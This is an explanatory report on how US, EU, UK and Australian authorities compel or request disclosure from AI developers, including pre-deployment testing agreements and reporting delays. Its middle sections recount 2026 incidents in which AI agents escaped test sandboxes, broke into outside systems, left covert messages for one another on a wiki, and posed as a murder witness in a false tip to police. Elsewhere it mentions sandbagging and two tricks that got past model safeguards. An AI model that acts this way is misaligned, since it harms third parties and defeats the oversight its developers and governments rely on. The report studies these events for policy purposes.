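# Compelled and Voluntary Disclosure: How Governments Obtain Information from AI Developers

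## What governments want from AI developers and the legal routes to it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have tried to find out what these companies are building, how dangerous it might be and what has gone wrong with it. Governments have often asked companies to share this information voluntarily, but some laws now require them to disclose it. The US government has also used powers that Congress created for national defense, and any government can make disclosure a condition of its purchases.

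Three public bodies appear repeatedly in this history. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

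### Why governments cannot see for themselves

By the time it releases a model, a developer knows which data went into training, which safety problems came up and how the model scored on the company's own tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that much of this information stays inside the company. Developers have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. They want to protect their intellectual property and their lead over competitors, and publishing details can make a model less secure.

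Once a model is released, governments can learn about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and rivals' comparisons. They have none of these sources for a model that only the company's own staff use, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that this makes internal use a different kind of problem for a regulator. The internal version may also be riskier. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research, and they may let an internal system read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with older industries. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols and results before and during testing, whereas most duties on AI developers begin when a model goes on the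 market.

A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company before demanding information from it. With an unreleased model, this becomes circular, because the regulator cannot yet demand the facts that would settle whether the law applies (how much computation went into the model, what it can do, and whether anyone is using it). Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025 that would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and the model itself on request. Officials would still have to know whom to ask. This is probably less of a problem for the handful of famous companies, since nobody doubts that OpenAI is a frontier developer. But officials who know that a company is covered may still not know which models it is currently running.

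### The kinds of information at stake

Government demands and the proposals of outside researchers come back to six kinds of information.

- Training compute and plans: how much calculation a model takes to train, when the company means to train it, and on what hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, wants mandatory reports on hardware stockpiles as well as capabilities. Without them, it argues, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew of it.
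- Test results, both from routine evaluations and from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.
- Access to the model itself, so that government staff can run their own tests. When this happens before the developer releases the model, it is pre-deployment access.
- Security practices, above all the protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it.
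- Use of unreleased models inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) breaks this down into the models' capabilities, their usage, the safety measures around them and their governance, and concedes that companies may treat any such list as a ceiling.
- Incident records: what a model did that it should not have done, whom it affected and when the company noticed.

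A single demand usually covers several kinds of information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information about training, who held a model's weights and how they protected them, and red-teaming results (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). The European Commission's first formal questions to developers, in August 2026, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

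Researchers have called for governments to learn more about what happens inside AI companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposed that developers share the capabilities, evaluations and safety measures of internal systems with selected agencies, and suggested that the government offer access to energy and better security in return. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation went further, proposing that companies be required to tell the US government what part AI plays in developing their new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Incident records became the priority in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on outside computer systems without permission.

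### Four legal routes

Governments reach this information by four routes, which differ in what the law does to a company that refuses.

1. A voluntary agreement is an arrangement to share models or information that a developer may decline or leave without breaking a law. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners receive them.
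2. A statutory request or standing duty rests on ordinary legislation, and a company that ignores it breaks the law. On 24 August 2026, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, recounts, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers under the EU AI Act.
3. An emergency-powers statute gives the executive wide economic powers for national defense or a declared emergency. In January 2024 the Biden administration began to require safety-test reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, as Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported.
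4. A procurement condition is a term that a company must accept in order to sell to the government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a requirement that frontier models bought with federal money reflect "objective truth", in the summary of Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

The statutory route has two forms. In a request, officials choose a company and put questions to it. Under a standing reporting duty, the law specifies what a company must report and when, without officials having to ask. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of certain risk assessments every quarter. The procurement example concerns how a model behaves, but a government could also use a contract to require test results or incident reports.

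Sanctions differ by legal route. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that rejects a procurement condition loses the sale. A company that leaves a voluntary agreement faces no legal penalty. One such agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety pact that six companies signed in September 2026 and that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that its terms left the companies largely to police themselves.

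The line between asking and compelling is blurred in practice, most of all in the United States. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly provides no authority for mandatory licensing of new models. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wondered whether early access would turn into "soft mandates", and TechTarget doubted that a company bidding for federal contracts could treat the review as optional. Events in October 2026 gave these doubts some support. A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A White House task force also told all AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional",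 though Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that its statement did not make clear what the penalties would be or how the requirement would be enforced.

Such threats may well work, but the arrangement remains voluntary in law, so a company that stops cooperating has broken no rule that a court could enforce.

### Creating a record, handing it over, giving access

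Governments can require AI developers to create a record, hand it over or give access for testing. These duties have quite different results, though public debate often conflates them. EU law contains all three. The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation and keep it current, but the company can keep the file until someone asks for it. A request for information (RFI) from the Commission under Article 91 of the Act requires the company to hand material over. Since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself, which requires access to them.

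A company can comply with one of these requirements and still tell the government little. If a law only requires companies to keep records, officials know the records exist but may never read them. If it only requires companies to hand records over, officials receive whatever the company happened to write down, so a demand for red-teaming results yields little from a developer that did no red-teaming. Kwon and Casper identify a subtler version of this problem in SB 53 and New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act. Both require quarterly reports on the risks of internal use, but the states receive summaries without the underlying evaluation data or raw incident logs. The company writes the summaries, and the regulator has no independent technical means of checking them.

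Access for testing avoids this problem because government staff produce their own evidence. But a test covers only the model the company supplies, as it is on that day, and reveals nothing about past incidents or future training plans. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several unsolved problems, including how to guarantee that the model a company deploys is the one testers evaluated, and how to stop a company from sandbagging, which means making a model look less capable than it is on tests of dangerous abilities. The paper also raises the question of whether companies would tell the government if they found that their systems were dangerous. Access for testing cannot ensure that they would, and a duty to hand over records helps only if someone was first required to record the finding.

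### Tests for comparing the routes

Readers can compare an executive order with a European regulation or a contract clause using six tests: coverage, timing, truthfulness and completeness, legal durability, company resistance and use.

Coverage means which companies and models an arrangement reaches. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, had earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements left out other frontier companies, and that the voluntary framework of 2026 could have the same gap if major developers decline to join. By contrast, the first EU requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Wording can also narrow coverage.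 SB 53 and the RAISE Act both tie one of their risk reviews to a decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

Officials need information early enough to act on it. Kwon and Casper report that, as the laws stood in January 2026, New York gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gave them 15 days. Both states shortened the deadline to 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Regular reports can be out of date when they arrive. A company may assess a system in January and then retrain it daily through February, so the next quarterly summary describes a system that has since changed considerably.

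Outsiders find it hardest to judge whether the information is true and complete, because the public rarely sees what a government received. It is often useful to ask what would expose or deter a false or partial answer, such as a government test of the same model, a whistleblower, a second source, or a penalty for lying. Without any of these, officials have to rely on the company's word.

The legal routes differ in durability. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months before President Trump rescinded it. A voluntary agreement can end whenever either side loses interest. Statutes are more durable, but federal law can displace state laws through pre-emption. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Trump administration had earlier made a framework for pre-empting state AI laws one of its priorities.

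Companies can resist by declining, by answering late or narrowly, by lobbying or by going to court. Open conflict is a poor measure of resistance. Republican officials and some technology lobby groups questioned the legality of using the Defense Production Act for AI reporting, yet Bullock and colleagues, writing in July 2024, knew of no lawsuit. Companies may have accepted the demand, or they may have found complying too small a burden to be worth fighting.

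The last test is whether the government can use what it receives. It needs people who understand the material, legal permission to pass it to the agency that can act, and somewhere safe to keep it. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. California and New York allow officials to forward reports to other parts of government. The rules are less clear for the 2026 federal framework. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had not published the framework, which left open whether participating companies may also share models with foreign governments. Test results are also less useful if people suspect that politics shaped them, and PBS News reported in November 2026 that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

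### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading US developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House; by the White House (2024) count, fifteen companies join that year.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 2023: The British government launches the body now called UK AISI.
- January 2024: The Commerce Department begins to require safety-test reports under the Defense Production Act.
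- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- July 2025: The AI Action Plan proposes a condition on federal purchases of frontier models.
- August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models take effect.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act.
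- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 2 August 2026: The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 9 October 2026: The White House task force declares incident reporting "not optional".
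- November 2026: The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as reported by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

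## What governments were told about the AI agent incidents of 2026

Between January and August 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly acted on computer systems that belonged to other people. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one.) Most were in tests or training runs at the time. Enough dates are now public to compare what happened with what governments heard and when.

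A report may be late because the company did not know about the incident, or because it knew and did not tell, so it helps to measure two delays separately. The detection delay is the time from the event until the company finds it, and the disclosure delay is the time from then until the company tells whoever was affected. Concealment can only happen during the disclosure delay, but that delay may also be long because of legal review, fact-checking or a misaddressed email.

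### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one a research prototype that it never intended to release. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. On 19 July it noticed suspicious activity that led it to its own models. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed a breach on 16 July.

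OpenAI had received earlier warnings about its test systems. On 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call investigated and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took one compromised system offline after a second alarm on 5 July, but resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

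So it is not obvious when "the company" knew. For the Hugging Face break-in, 19 July seems the fair date, since the earlier alarms came before it. But some employees knew by late May that the containment was failing. A rule requiring companies to report failed containment, and not only harm to outsiders, could have given a government six weeks' warning.

The break-in affected no government's systems, so governments' interest in it was regulatory. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI mentions Hugging Face and the public, but no regulator, in the summary of dates that opens its report. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the office judged these insufficient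 and sent formal requests. Voluntary documents do not necessarily count as an incident report under Article 55, and without a date for the handover, nobody can calculate the delay.

Whether Article 55 applied at all is also disputed. Constantin reports that lawyers read the Act's research exemption as covering testing, and the prototype that did most of the damage was plainly a research model. Even if the article did apply, the AI Office could not have enforced the duty when OpenAI made its public disclosure, because the Office's enforcement powers began 12 days later.

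OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside findings from two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Most companies publish much less after a security failure. But in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. By then, 51 House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic for details that the companies had "been reluctant to volunteer", according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

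### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This is the best documented of the incidents, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from these documents.

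OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. The company wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. It therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The size of the search largely explains the time taken to find the breach, but not the time taken to report it.

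The notice was also easy to miss. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 am, Australian time, to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. Further down, the email said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing. It seems to have treated the breach largely as a flaw in someone else's software and reported it through the normal channel for such flaws, as it had in July when it told a software supplier about a weakness that its agents had exploited. The message would probably have been passed on sooner if it had opened by saying that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system.

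The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI accounted for the first 83 days of that delay and the Australian bureaucracy for the last nine. Services Australia's security staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, like the prime minister's office, learned of the breach nine days after the email.

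Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and said officials did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained mainly that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, and that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. The tabled messages show, however, that officials feared OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

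Australia had no dedicated AI safety law that could have set OpenAI a deadline. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the government's case for introducing such a law in 2027.

### Anthropic's models and outside organizations

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July also led a competitor, Anthropic, to discover incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company began searching its cybersecurity test records two days after the announcement. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Three organizations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents on Friday 24 July, sent notices on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. At first it could reach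 only two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic described this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

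The July search also missed a case. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January, in a set of test runs it had not scanned. It disclosed the intrusion on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had notified everyone affected and widened the search to roughly 481 million records, finding nothing else of similar or greater severity. The July account looks honest about what Anthropic knew then, but it was incomplete, and Anthropic found the gap only because it was preparing records for METR.

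Anthropic has not named the organizations. Its legal position in the EU is the same as OpenAI's, including the dispute over whether the Act applies to testing. In the United States, no federal AI law required either company to notify an agency.

### The visa applications and the Philadelphia tip

The incidents that drew the strongest reaction from US officials required little hacking skill. During testing in May, one of Anthropic's models submitted a visa application through the State Department's public website, and 19 more followed in August. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of them. In another test on 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might know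 about the case.

Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. Police said it found the fake murder tip on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and contacted the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI.

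The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic called them. They then found it in their website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

In its report, Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, when Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping as it should. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It declined to name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. (The Straits Times lists the White House among the organizations affected, which appears to be a misreading of Anthropic's statement about the briefing.) The number of visa applications and the date Anthropic found the police tip became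 public through the State Department and the police. Readers could not have worked out from Anthropic's report alone how late it was.

All these notices came before the task force's "not optional" statement, which it issued in response to them.

### How long each report took

The table gives the delays in days. Where a company or agency gave only a month, the range covers the whole month, and "late September" means 21 to 30 September. The dates come from the two companies, Philadelphia police, the State Department and the Australian documents.

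| Incident (company) | Event | Company found it | Company told those affected | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 6–8 | 1 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 | At least 29 |
| Three organizations, earliest case (Anthropic) | April | 24 July | 27 July | 85–114 | 3 |
| Fourth organization (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 182–242 | Up to 39 |
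| First visa application (Anthropic) | May | Late September | 8 October | 113–152 | 8–17 |
| Nineteen visa applications (Anthropic) | August | Late September | 8 October | 21–60 | 8–17 |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 |

In every case except possibly the Medicare breach, the company took longer to discover the incident than to report it after discovering it. Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, but 72 of them passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The Australian complaint about slow disclosure is better founded, because OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it sent an email.

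California requires incidents to be reported within 15 days of discovery, though to the state and not to the body whose system a model entered. If the same deadline had applied to the notices in these incidents, OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would have met it, as would Anthropic's to the three organizations and to the police. The State Department notice may or may not have met it, depending on which day in late September Anthropic found the applications. The Medicare notice would have missed it by at least two weeks. Because the deadline runs from discovery, it would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the police tip, or the six months or more before it found the January intrusion.

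### How far the delays can be trusted

The evidence therefore favors late detection over concealment, but this conclusion is tentative, most obviously because the companies supplied nearly all the discovery dates. Australia's documents and the Philadelphia police statement give some dates from government sources, but even there, a government could only repeat what the company had told it about when the company discovered the incident internally.

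The table also includes only reported incidents, so any that a company successfully hid would be missing. One case from the same summer very nearly stayed hidden. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki for programmers and used it to leave messages for one another, making more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this weeks before the public did, but confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it in early September. This is the clearest case of late disclosure in the record. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says that it chose not to publish because the episode was similar to ones it had already shared, and that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how to share such incidents.

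Six independent investigators then helped Reuters identify ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in the same way, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. This activity was closer to spam than to hacking, and OpenAI may well have thought it trivial. During September, OpenAI also published six reports of what it called unexpected or concerning behavior by its models.

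OpenAI's explanation for its silence about the wiki suggests that a company can know about an event, decide in good faith that it does not matter much, and say nothing. Anthropic made a similar judgment when it ranked the visa applications and the police tip as much less serious than its earlier break-ins. That ranking is probably right by Anthropic's measure, which considers security and the model's intentions. But the task force described the same events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", and the police saw a machine posing as a witness in a murder case. As long as companies decide which incidents are serious enough to report, governments will tend to hear late, or not at all, about those that only governments consider serious.

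Late detection is also sometimes the developer's fault, since a developer decides how closely to monitor its own tests. Anthropic could have looked for intrusions in May, but it started later, because a competitor had published, and found its first three within two days. Stanciuc cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's monitoring systems were switched off during some earlier tests. If a law counts the reporting deadline from discovery and sets no standard for monitoring, a company will have less to report if it monitors less.

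The United Kingdom learned about one group of incidents without depending on a developer. UK AISI had turned on internet access for its own cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute published its findings on 4 August. This way of finding out has a real drawback, since the government's testers caused the incident themselves, but it also gave them the full record of what the model had done. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more. The company's own study of the runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed on 23 October, 80 days after the institute's report.

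## Voluntary testing agreements with the US and UK governments

UK AISI could test Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 because Anthropic gave it permission. Four weeks after the institute published its account of what the model had done to outside systems, Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which the institute did not get to test before release. British law gave officials no power to require a test. The US government also needs developers' consent to test an unreleased model, though it has more ways to press them to agree.

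### From the 2023 commitments to the agreements of 2026

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They did not agree to let the government do the testing, and the United States did not yet have an agency set up for it. Outside researchers have since scored companies against these promises.

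Developers agreed at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to submit new models to the British institute, according to a parliamentary committee chair quoted by UKAuthority.

The first American agreements followed on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the US institute access to their major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute and the companies also planned joint research on how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

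They nevertheless outlasted the binding Executive Order 14110, and carried on under officials who renamed the institute and then renegotiated the terms.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* disclosed the renegotiation on 5 May 2026, along with new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the revised terms reflected the AI Action Plan and directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It did not list the changes, but the stated purposes had shifted. In 2024 the US institute planned to give companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart. The 2026 announcement concentrates on national security and international AI competition, and does not mention Britain.

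The companies also had self-interested reasons to sign in May. In April Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public, and by May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, citing sources at top AI companies, described the developers as cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps". A security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) also suspected a commercial motive, reasoning that government testing makes AI look dangerous and so increases demand for security products.

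### How a test works

A test begins when a developer offers CAISI a model, usually before releasing it. Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main contact in the US government for such testing.

The version of a model that customers will get has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, so testing it mostly measures how well the refusals hold. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can then find out what the model could do if someone stole its weights or found a way around the refusals.

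Other tests target the safeguards themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, in non-public configurations, along with internal security information. The researchers also had early safeguards and data from its classifiers (filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs), and tried to get past these safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

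The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. This presumably lets officials check a model's answers against classified information, for example about weapons, that they could not take to a company's office. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across government.

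Neither of NIST's announcements commits a company to a minimum testing period. A developer could therefore give testers a model a few days before launch and still truthfully call this pre-deployment testing, although the testers would have little time to find subtle problems and the company would have even less time to fix them.

After testing, CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides how to respond. NIST calls the hoped-for outcome "voluntary product improvements". Officials in other agencies may also see the findings. It is unclear from the announcements whether CAISI may publish the findings without the developer's consent, and the announcements contain no commitments to the public or Congress.

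### What is public about the results

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with announced agreements before that day, so most of the evaluations were probably of their models. NIST did not break the number down by company or by whether the tests took place before or after release. It also did not say whether any developer had delayed or changed a model as a result. As SecureWorld argued, such delays or changes would be a better measure of CAISI's worth than the number of models it has tested.

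Some detailed results are public. In late 2024 the US and British institutes jointly published reports on their pre-release tests of two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with the two institutes. SecureWorld reports, for example, that testers could get past Anthropic's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping some characters for others. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

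So the tests find real flaws, and companies fix at least some of them. But this evidence is selective, because a company is much more likely to describe a flaw it repaired than one it chose not to fix. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing. That total also doesn't show how many the companies repaired.

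In 2024, the House of Commons science committee wanted the institute to disclose which models it had tested before release, a summary of the results, and whether it had asked for changes, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The last item matters most because outsiders could have checked whether a company acted on the institute's requests if officials had published them.

### Britain's access and the autumn of 2026

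UK AISI has more experience testing models than most governments do, but it has no legal power to obtain them. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped societal risks such as bias and misinformation from its remit. This brought its interests closer to those of the Trump administration but did not guarantee its access to models.

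As early as 2024, the science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that some developers had not given the institute their models before release, despite the promise made at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. The MPs relied on press reports rather than their own evidence. They recommended that the next government publicly name any developer that failed to submit its models, which was about as strong a penalty as a voluntary system could have.

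The refusal of September 2026 is much better documented. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given comparable American organizations access before launch but not UK AISI, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute in this way. A few days later, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

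On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted these launches as the institute's second setback in a month.

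Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic came closest to an explanation when it announced Mythos 5.1. It said the model was available only to a set of US organizations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

The White House said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense for a model that finds software flaws quickly, since defenders need time to repair their systems before others learn what to attack. It is a weaker reason to keep the model from an allied government's testers, who are looking for such dangers. The official who spoke to Politico also said the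 request was standing policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously stopped the institute from testing a major model before launch.

The administration reversed itself within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the report and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House had not immediately commented. A day later the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

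Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was probably closer to 40 days, counting from its release on 1 September. eWeek pointed out that a late review can still uncover problems, but that the best time to change a model's safeguards is before launch. By 12 October customers were already using Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, so the testers had missed the chance to prompt changes before those launches.

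Formally the White House had only made a request, but after the government's actions that summer, Anthropic had good reason to treat it as something more. It would therefore be unfair to say that the two companies simply broke their word. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government used an export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) describes how Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organizations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approved companies' releases.

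Britain therefore needs consent from the developer and, in practice, the US government for access. British ministers could offer a company better terms or threaten to name it publicly, but neither would have helped much in September.

### Plans for a British power to require access

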